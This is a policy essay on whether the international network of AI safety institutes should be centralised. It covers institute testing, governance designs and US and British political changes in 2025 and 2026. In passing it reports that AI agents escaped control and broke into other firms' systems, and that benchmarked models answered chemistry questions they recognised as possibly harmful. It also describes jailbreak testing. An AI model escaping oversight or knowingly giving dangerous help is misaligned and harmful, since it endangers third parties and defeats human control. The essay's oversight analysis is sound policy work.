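# Centralised or hybrid AI safety governance: protection from political change and the difficulty of winning states' agreement

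## The network of AI safety institutes and what centralising it would mean

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed early in 2024. Their names vary and some have changed (the British one is now the AI Security Institute), but they all do much the same job. In November 2024 ten governments brought their institutes together in a loose international network. Each institute still depends on its own government for money and instructions, so an election at home or a dispute between governments can change what it does or whether it takes part in the network. One remedy is to move the work into a central international body, and politicians, scientists and company heads have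 all proposed versions of this.

### What the institutes do

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists nine functions drawn from the institutes' public statements. Most institutes take on the first seven: researching safety tools, building software for tests, testing AI systems, writing standards and guidelines, publicising their findings, convening outside experts, and promoting the guidelines abroad. Only the EU's AI Office performs the eighth, investigating breaches of domestic rules. The ninth is encouraging domestic innovation.

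Institutes need the companies most for testing. Some developers let some institutes test a model before its public release, and the institutes can continue testing it afterwards. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the British institute, AISI, published in February 2026, gives a fair picture of how such a test, usually called an evaluation, should run. The evaluator first decides what the test is meant to show, for instance whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance by rewording prompts, adjusting settings or adding software that lets the model use tools. An evaluator interested in ordinary use would do less of this and test the model as customers encounter it. Someone reads the transcripts to find faults in the test itself. The evaluator then reports the method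 and the uncertainty so that another team could repeat the work. Each step involves choices, so two competent teams can get different results from the same model.

The institutes are small. CSIS put the typical budget in late 2024 at around $10 million a year and the typical staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30, most of them technical. Britain's institute was the exception, with about £50 million a year, and the safety unit of the EU AI Office expected to have about 50 people. The American institute is part of NIST, the national standards agency, while South Korea's is in an electronics research institute and Singapore's is in a university centre. All of them signed up to the same one-line mission, but the Centre for Future Generations notes in *The AI Safety Institute Network* that each institute decides what that mission means in practice.

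An institute that wants to examine an unreleased model generally has to ask the developer for it. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* says that the first institutes mostly lack direct regulatory power, with some variation between jurisdictions. The main exception is the EU, whose AI Act gives the AI Office authority over developers. Elsewhere, cooperation is voluntary. The British institute, AISI, reports that it has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute in 2024, told CSIS that she had commitments from all the leading developers.

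Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that a key reason the companies agree is that they operate in the United States and Britain, whose governments can put pressure on them. If that is right, the voluntary system depends on an unspoken threat from national governments, and an international body would start without that leverage.

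### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network's founding document is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text is short and cautiously worded. The leaders "articulate our shared ambition" to develop a network, and their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and exchanging evaluations, in several cases only "where appropriate". The statement does not oblige any government to act, and it creates no office or budget.

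By the time the institutes met in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined the list, while Germany and Italy had dropped off it and took part only through the EU. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member and had no official national institute at the time, although *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) counts the Chinese AI Safety Network among the bodies that may play a similar role.

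According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), the United States took the first chair and the members settled on four areas of work:

- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing models
- common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- global inclusion and the sharing of information

The meeting's headline figure was more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video. The United States put in $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, for work in the agency's partner countries. Australia counted $1.42 million a year of spending by its own science agency. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute's programme. Two American foundations and a fund supported by AI developers and philanthropies provided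 the remaining $4.25 million. The total comes to about $11 million only if one counts a single year of the Korean pledge. Each member paid into its own programme and they added up the figures, without setting up a common fund.

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model on general academic knowledge, several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, where a model makes things up about a text it has been given. The main lesson was that small differences in how the teams ran the test could change the results, which is a good reason for institutes to agree on procedures. But anyone could download Llama, so the institutes did not need a company's permission, and the test does not show whether a developer would give ten governments access to an unreleased model at once.

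The Network's ambitions have stayed about the same since then. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members in July 2026, when they met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. The document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, eliciting capabilities and keeping logs. The members also divided up some open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems and not only the model inside them, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first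 when time and computing power are short. All of this work, by AISI's account, concerns how to measure, and each government still decides how to respond to an alarming result.

### Centralisation, fragmentation and what lies between

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralisation as the degree to which the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues falls to a single institution. They stress that centralisation is a matter of degree. World trade is highly, but not entirely, centralised under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is much less centralised.

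They define fragmentation as a patchwork of international bodies that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. A regime complex is a network of three or more international arrangements on one issue, with overlapping members, interactions that can cause problems, and usually nobody in charge of the whole. Their example of such a problem is hydrofluorocarbons. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The treaty was therefore promoting gases that climate negotiators were trying to reduce, and governments took decades to amend it.

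AI already has a regime complex, and the Network is one part of it. The G7 has a code of conduct for developers, the OECD has policy frameworks, the International Organization for Standardization writes technical standards, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Many of the same governments belong to most of these bodies, and no body has authority over the others.

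Hybrid models centralise some functions, such as testing methods or incident reporting, and leave others to states or smaller groups. Since centralisation is a matter of degree, nearly every real arrangement is a hybrid, and the term is useful only when writers specify which functions would be centralised.

Cihon and colleagues reach a cautious, conditional verdict on centralisation. In its favour they count political power, because a strong single body can keep policy coherent, and efficiency, because poorer states and civil society groups do not have to send people to many separate meetings. Against it they count slowness, brittleness and the tension between breadth (how many states take part) and depth (how much the arrangement requires of them). They think forum shopping, where a government chooses whichever body suits it, and policy coordination could each count for or against centralisation.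 They conclude that a well-designed body with a coherent set of issues could be a real improvement, that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation, and that in the meantime someone should monitor whether the existing bodies are organising themselves. They also warn that the underlying problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would only add a layer to it. They wrote before the first safety institute existed and chose to discuss centralisation in the abstract, so their analysis cannot settle whether the institutes should be centralised, though it does establish that the question has no answer until somebody specifies the body.

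### Five things that could move

Centralising the institutes' work could mean moving any of five things, and a government might willingly give up one but refuse to give up another.

Authority is the right to set rules, demand a test or hold back a release. The Network has none, and in 2024 only one of its members, the EU AI Office, had much. That office is a product of centralisation on a regional scale, in which national governments gave a shared office powers over the developers of the largest models. Yet Adan and colleagues observed in the same year that the American and British institutes, which had no such powers, had the closest working relationships with the companies. Authority does not automatically bring access to companies, or the reverse.

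The Network's members have not pooled any money. Adan and colleagues propose a joint fund, at first from voluntary contributions and later perhaps under a formula based on the size of each economy. They argue that a fund would be fairer, because poorer members cannot join projects they are unable to pay for, and that it would provide continuity, because the Network's joint projects now last only as long as individual institutes find time for them. Members could also pool staff without pooling money. Institutes can lend each other people, and governments could create something the Network lacks, a corps of evaluators who work for an international employer and keep their posts when a minister changes.

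Testing involves both choosing a method and running tests on models. The members have centralised the method a little, with the best-practice document of 2026, but ten institutes could all follow one manual and never share a result. AISI's list of open questions from February 2026 includes which information evaluators should share, since an openly described method can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

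Model access is the hardest of the five to centralise. For now, Adan and colleagues advised against having companies give pre-release access to the Network as a whole, though they thought it would let more institutes test and let a company deal with one counterpart instead of several. Details of an unreleased system are commercially valuable and could help a rival or a hostile state build something similar, so every additional recipient adds risk, especially one with weak cybersecurity. The companies probably prefer to choose whom they deal with, and the American and British institutes may not be keen to share their privileged position. The Network also has no way to press a company that declines. A central body with better security than its members could weaken the security objection, but it would still have no way to press companies unless states gave it legal powers.

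### Six designs, from a coordinator to an inspectorate

The designs range from the present arrangement to a treaty-based agency. Proposals tend to be vaguest about money, so the third column is partly inferred from the institutions that each design copies.

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| National coordinator (the present Network) | Members, by consensus or by opting in | Each government for its own institute; the coordinator for its extra work | National institutes |
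| Rotating secretariat | Members, with the current host shaping the agenda | The current host, for administration | National institutes |
| Secretariat fixed in one country | Members, with a permanent office preparing decisions | Mainly the host, unless members share the cost | National institutes |
| Secretariat inside an intergovernmental organisation | Members, under that organisation's procedures | Members, by a formula such as share of GDP | National institutes |
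| Joint research laboratory (CERN pattern) | A council of member states | Member states, by a formula | The laboratory's own scientists |
| Treaty agency (IAEA pattern) | Member states through a governing board, within the treaty | Member states, through compulsory dues | The agency's inspectors |

The Network is at the bottom of the scale and barely counts as an organisation. In late 2024 it had no secretariat. The British and American institutes, with help from other departments of their governments, organised the meetings and circulated information at their own taxpayers' expense. Adan and colleagues called it a gathering of entities rather than an entity itself. Decisions rested on consensus or on members opting in, mostly because members had not agreed on another method. CSIS thought this helped build trust but made it harder to get things done. It wanted members' influence to match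 their contributions, which would have put the United States and Britain in the lead. Britain has been the Network's coordinator since December 2025, which makes it clear who is responsible for the job, but the coordinator is still a national institute with a national budget.

A secretariat would be the next step up. The three versions in the table come from *Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, written shortly before the San Francisco meeting. The secretariat would align research agendas, run working groups, standardise evaluations, handle admissions, raise funds and speak for the Network abroad.

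In the rotating version, which resembles the G7, members take turns as host, so each gets a share of influence and no one dominates. However, every new host can shift the agenda, files and know-how get lost at each handover, and long projects suffer. A permanent secretariat in one country, for which The Future Society cites the World Bank as an example, provides continuity. But the other members may come to see the office as an instrument of the host, and some may never fully join.

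The third version places the secretariat in an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. This brings legal immunities, a structured way of sharing costs, and contact with countries that have no institute. But The Future Society expects slow procedures, a shift in focus from the most advanced models to whatever a wide membership can agree on, and awkward relations with companies, which might become less willing to provide access.

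Adan and colleagues preferred a secretariat that combined a small permanent core from the most developed institutes, at the time the British and American ones, with one to three rotating members. They wanted to keep the secretariat modest so that it would not become a power centre of its own, and they pointed out that secretariats tend to grow.

In all of these arrangements, the national institutes continue to do the testing and companies continue to deal with each institute separately. A secretariat inside the OECD would change who convenes the meetings and who pays for them. If a member government closed its institute, the secretariat would lose a participant and could do very little about it.

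A joint laboratory for AI, modelled on CERN, would break with that pattern by employing its own scientists on its own computers. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva where member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for an AI equivalent in the *New York Times* in 2017, arguing that academic groups were too small for the basic problems of AI and companies too busy with their own products. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, sets out a version for safety. Its "AI Safety Project" would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models, because safety research is a public good that individual firms have too little reason to fund. The paper also warns that the project could draw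 safety researchers away from the companies, where the most advanced models are, and that the companies might refuse access for security reasons.

A laboratory could avoid the second difficulty by building frontier models itself, which is what some people who ask for a "CERN for AI" mean. It would then need a budget on the scale of the leading developers'. The first collective funding announcement by the governments that would have to provide it came to about $11 million, and the funding was not really collective. A laboratory that only studied other people's models would be much cheaper, but it would have to ask the developers for access.

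The last design is a treaty agency with the right to inspect, and it has the most prominent supporters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. Their agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers comply with safety standards and restrict deployment. They argued that the technology was too powerful and the danger too great for governments merely to react. They wanted the agency to limit itself to existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general,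 said the next month that he would favour an agency modelled on the IAEA.

The idea returned in September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed that UN members work towards an institution that would set standards, facilitate verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain thresholds. Støre compared it with the IAEA and said that warnings from people inside the AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the agency that inspects for chemical weapons, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now manage AI. The same week, a candidate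 to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation like that of nuclear weapons, according to the headline of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

It is less clear how much the Nordic initiative's backers have endorsed. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* says Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, along with mandatory risk assessments before release. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* counts more than 30 countries behind the joint declaration, but describes it as a call to build on existing mechanisms while exploring whether a new institution is needed, which is much weaker than support for inspectors.

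Some proposals stop short of inspection. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They said the industry's voluntary commitments are not enough. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had backed a "global standards body" that summer. Such a body would write rules and collect incident reports centrally but could leave testing where it is, so it would be a hybrid, even though its supporters describe it as a single global authority.

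Regroup Playbook also objects to the nuclear model itself. States kept nuclear technology secret from the start, while AI is already part of daily life, so Regroup Playbook recommends looking at aviation, where common rules have developed alongside a large commercial industry. The comparison with aviation is fair for everyday AI but weaker for the few companies that train the most advanced models, because they also keep their most important work secret. Inspection is a more awkward problem. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal material, but an AI inspector would need access to the unreleased model, and probably to the data centre and the developer's internal records, which companies and their governments are least inclined to show to foreigners.

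Whether centralising is worthwhile depends first on insulation, the extent to which safety work continues unchanged when a government that supports it changes its mind. Such changes, called political fluctuation here, follow elections, new leaders and diplomatic disputes. The Future Society warned in 2024 that institutes which rely heavily on one another would suffer if "political shifts or diplomatic tensions" ended their cooperation. The question is whether a central body would insulate the work from these shifts or would still depend, less directly, on the same governments.

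Centralising the network also depends on buy-in, meaning a state's real acceptance of an arrangement. Signing an agreement is the weakest sign of buy-in. Contributing money is a stronger sign, giving access to models is stronger still, and complying with a rule the state dislikes is the strongest. It is unclear whether enough states, above all the United States and China, would comply with a central body's rules when they dislike them.

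## How changes of government have altered the institutes and their network

A government that changes its mind about AI safety can alter its institute's name, mandate, budget and staff, access to companies' models, and role abroad. The name is a poor guide to the rest, although it attracts the most comment. The American institute has had three names since 2023. Its access to unreleased models widened after the first renaming, and its heaviest losses came in the spring and summer of 2026, while its name stayed the same.

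### From Biden's institute to CAISI

Under Joe Biden, the US AI Safety Institute tested new models with the companies that made them, and politicians of both parties thought the work important, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the institute took no part in that winter's AI summit in Paris and narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, the new administration's cost-cutting team. In late May, Axios reported that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

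Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but also said in the same statement that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. FedScoop noticed the same shift in tone but judged that CAISI's primary role was "more or less the same". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, approved of the focus on security flaws and model evaluation, and said that lawmakers now had to provide resources and authority.

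CAISI's mandate still included testing. It was also to be industry's main point of contact in the government, write security guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers, as SSTI, an organisation that follows technology policy, reported at the time. But the Commerce Department also instructed it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The American member of a cooperative network therefore now had written orders to resist some of what other members might want. This is a larger change than the new name, and it affects CAISI's participation abroad much more than its laboratory work.

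One project continued through both of the institute's name changes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a research agreement in February 2025. Scale published the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, in October 2026. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic but ambiguous in purpose, since the same procedure might produce a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier tests mostly asked models for openly harmful things.

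Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, and they did not become more reluctant when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The figures are Scale's own, and the company wants to build more such tests for the government. But the government chose chemistry as the subject, and studying how much a novice could learn from a chatbot about making something dangerous is safety research, whatever it is called.

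Cooperation inside the government grew too. The institute had brought experts from six departments and agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), into TRAINS, a taskforce on national security testing. NIST reports that by May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

CAISI's access to models also improved. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply a version with reduced or absent safeguards, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

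OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the institute since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's policies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026), all five major American developers were now taking part, and the centre's core work was still to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Testing had continued for almost a year after "safety" was dropped from the institute's name in 2025.

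### The losses of 2026

The same article warns that the administration could reshape CAISI whenever it liked, because the centre had no permanent legal standing. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it that standing, but none had passed.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to direct CAISI. The White House forced him out after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of AI. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months.

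In June, White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026). They also made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally. The halt was meant to last while officials carried out an executive order that Trump had just signed. Some people in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the job CAISI was already doing.

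That order created a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models. The director of the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that one agency both writes and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. She proposes that independent research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the partners.

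Losing the ability to publish may matter more to a network of institutes than either new name. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers. The analysts in the Hindustan Times story thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. An institute that cannot publish a result at home will presumably find it harder to share one with nine foreign partners.

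The halt does not seem to have been total. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the order had gone out. NIST also recorded that CAISI had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that spring. Officials may have been less reluctant to publish the faults of foreign models than those of American ones, though a single listing is weak evidence for that. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

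Control then moved closer to the president. In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the president's science office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left.

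The Associated Press reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), that the centre had lost staff and had no permanent leader, with the head of NIST filling in. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

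### "Super intelligence" and the autumn of 2026

The centre's third name has the least to do with its work. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an order, set out in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, on their websites and in most other documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) explains that the new term for now covers the same technologies as the old one, though Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

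NIST had retitled its main AI page by the following day. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate hardly changed, and most of the edits replaced "AI" with "SI". It still includes the voluntary agreements, the focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, the work with defence and intelligence agencies, and the instruction to resist burdensome foreign rules.

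On the day he signed the order, Trump also concluded the White House Accord, a voluntary pact with the heads of leading AI companies. The companies had recently reported that AI agents had escaped control and broken into other firms' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the executives agreed to work with independent auditors, who would check whether systems behave as their designers intend, and to try to keep their tools from breaking into computers in unintended ways. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not said how it will check that the companies comply.

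Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026) that the Accord does not require companies to report anything to a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines. The Accord seems to leave most testing to the developers, and Lee and Hedlin think it is an open question whether any government body would have the computing power to repeat the tests.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, so none of the four runs the department that contains CAISI. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond, and will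 also examine how companies report breaches and other incidents. It is not a regulator, so another body would have to turn its advice into enforceable rules.

This was a partial return to safety. The president, who had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, now had a pact on auditing and a group studying the risks. But he described the Force's job as keeping America ahead, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Both men had responded to some alarming incidents by adding institutions beside CAISSI, without taking up the programme of 2023. It was still unclear what CAISSI would do for either the Accord or the Force.

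### Britain changes one word

Britain's institute has faced less disruption. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and it survived Labour's election victory in July 2024. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but he narrowed its stated concerns to serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would not cover bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. This mandate overlaps heavily with the one Lutnick wrote four months later, and two governments with quite different politics had found the same part of the subject easiest to defend. Unlike Lutnick's, the British mandate contains no instruction to resist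 foreign regulation, and the institute took on more international work after the renaming.

The American and British institutes differ most in funding. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Lee and Hedlin give $15 million for CAISI and almost $90 million for the British institute, roughly six times as much. The American figures may differ because they count different funds. Both sources put the British budget above the £50 million or so that CSIS reported in late 2024, so it appears to have grown since the institute dropped "safety" from its name.

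The United States has a much smaller testing body than Britain, although it produces far more models. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers in the previous year and one from British developers. When CAISI was first renamed, Axios suggested that spending on NIST would be a better sign of the administration's priorities than the name. Nearly a year and a half later, that spending was not encouraging.

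### What happened to the Network

The Network dropped "safety" from its name after its two leading members had dropped it from theirs. Its members confirmed the new name, which replaced "safety" with "measurement" and "evaluation", when they met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal in its headline. The UK government instead described the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, and its ministers justified the work by saying that people must trust AI before they will adopt it.

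The Network had no common mandate, budget or right of access to lose, so only its name and participation could change much. All ten members stayed. The United States, the Network's first chair, no longer led it after Britain became coordinator, but it did not withdraw its technical work. AISI acknowledges that the Network's best-practice document of July 2026 builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to evaluation. The next documents will focus particularly on AI agents, the systems behind that year's break-ins.

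There is some evidence that the network's subject changed along with its name. The questions that members and companies left open after San Diego included whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. AISI records the argument that a risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario, and the reply that some evaluations do not measure risk at all. A network of safety institutes might have been expected to start from harm, which is only one possible reason to measure something in a network devoted to measurement. The members did agree that evaluators should test models in different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each.

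One of their own joint exercises had given them evidence for this. Singapore's institute led a test of two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with violent or non-violent crime, some tried to extract private information or copyrighted material, and others were jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. A second AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked them. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and the AI grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. An institute that tested only in English and relied on an AI grader alone could therefore miss failures that speakers of other languages would encounter.

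This sort of project survives political change easily because it needs native speakers, whom no single institute has in every language, and it embarrasses no government. A joint test of an unreleased model is more politically sensitive. The American and British institutes carried out a joint pre-deployment test while both still had "safety" in their names, but that test involved two close allies, not all of the network's ten members.

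### Capture, or survival under another label

One reading of this record is that politicians took control of the work, since officials forced out a director over his former employer, stopped the reports, removed an announcement and brought senior staff under the White House. The other reading is that technical staff kept their projects going by accepting whatever label their ministers preferred. DualChem, the growth of TRAINS and the Network's documents support this second reading.

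Both are right, for different periods. The second fits Britain, the Network and the United States in 2025, when names and speeches changed but the testing continued. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, explains why this works. She advises looking for policies that reduce risk and also serve governments' other goals. Her example is the British institute's monitoring of AI capabilities, which ministers who want growth can use to spot trends and ministers who worry about national security can use to understand threats. If she is right, the new labels did more than disguise the safety work, because they also gave governments that had lost interest in safety another reason to keep paying for the tests.

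Capture describes the United States in 2026 better than neglect does. The White House tightened its control over CAISI because it had become more interested in safety, whereas the usual explanation is that a government loses interest and neglects its institute. Anthropic's Mythos model, which could carry out cyberattacks, had alarmed the administration, and by May officials were considering a compulsory review of models before release. Once the tests seemed to matter for national security, more powerful officials wanted to run them. While it was neglected, CAISI had little money but was fairly free to publish. Greater political attention has removed much of that freedom and, so far, has not noticeably increased its funding.

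Interest in AI safety fell a long way between the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 and the Paris "AI Action Summit" of 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone expected interest to return. She suggested that an incident or a startling new capability might reverse the trend, and advised people to have proposals ready. Both came in 2026, but the proposals adopted were a classified threshold, a voluntary pact and a task force under the director of national intelligence. None of them gave the existing institute more money or a firmer legal basis. If the task force's 120 days began with Trump's announcement, its report is due around the start of February 2027. The report could recommend building up CAISSI or handing more of the institute's work to the security agencies.

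## The argument that a central body would be protected from politics

The White House could stop CAISI from publishing because CAISI is part of the American government. An international body would not be, and the argument that centralisation would insulate safety work begins with that difference. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. National politics reaches safety work through an institute's mandate, budget, appointments and participation abroad.
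2. A central body closes these channels or makes them narrower.
3. A central body opens no other channel that is as dangerous.
4. So the work is safer in a central body.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise about national politics comes close to describing what happened in 2025 and 2026. The two premises about a central body concern an institution that does not exist, so the evidence for them has to come from theories of why governments hand over authority and from organisations in other fields.

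### What politics takes away and what it supplies

In those two years, Washington used all of these channels except the budget, which it nearly used too. British ministers mainly changed the institute's mandate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two such changes in 15 months, and argues that when the institute dropped bias and discrimination from its mandate, the people affected by them lost a place to contest what AI systems do.

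Testing continued in both countries throughout 2025, so one could argue that a new mandate mostly changes the wording. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, however, calls the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. That is hard to reconcile with the best-practice document that the members finished a few months later, which builds on an American guide. But the changes in 2025 were milder than what the White House did in 2026, and safer wording in the mandate could not have protected the American staff from that.

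A bigger difficulty for the argument is that an institute also depends on politics for much of what it has. If companies grant access partly because of government pressure, as Adan and colleagues suggested, the connection to government that helps an institute get access also exposes it to interference.

### Why a government would tie its successor's hands

In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) ask why states set up formal organisations when they could simply meet and agree on things, and single out two properties, centralisation and independence. Centralisation gives states a standing office to run their joint activities. Independence lets that office act with some freedom within limits the states have set. Insulation from politics requires both. The Network's coordinator provides a little centralisation but has hardly any independence, since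 it is an arm of the British government.

Political scientists call handing over authority "delegation". Büthe's *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, a review of a collection on the subject, quotes the editors' definition of delegation as a revocable "grant of authority" that enables one party to act on behalf of another. A central body's protection from politics is therefore limited, because governments can take back the authority they gave it. A treaty can only make doing so slow, expensive or embarrassing.

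A government might still want such a treaty because it may not trust itself or its successor to keep to the policy. Economists have described the same problem with inflation. A government that promises stable prices will be tempted to overstimulate the economy before an election, and people expect this, so they don't believe the promise. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments delegate monetary policy to an independent agent. As Lall explains in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), this works if the agent wants the same outcome both when the government makes the promise and later, when the government would like to break it. The promise then becomes a credible commitment, meaning that others believe it because it is difficult to break.

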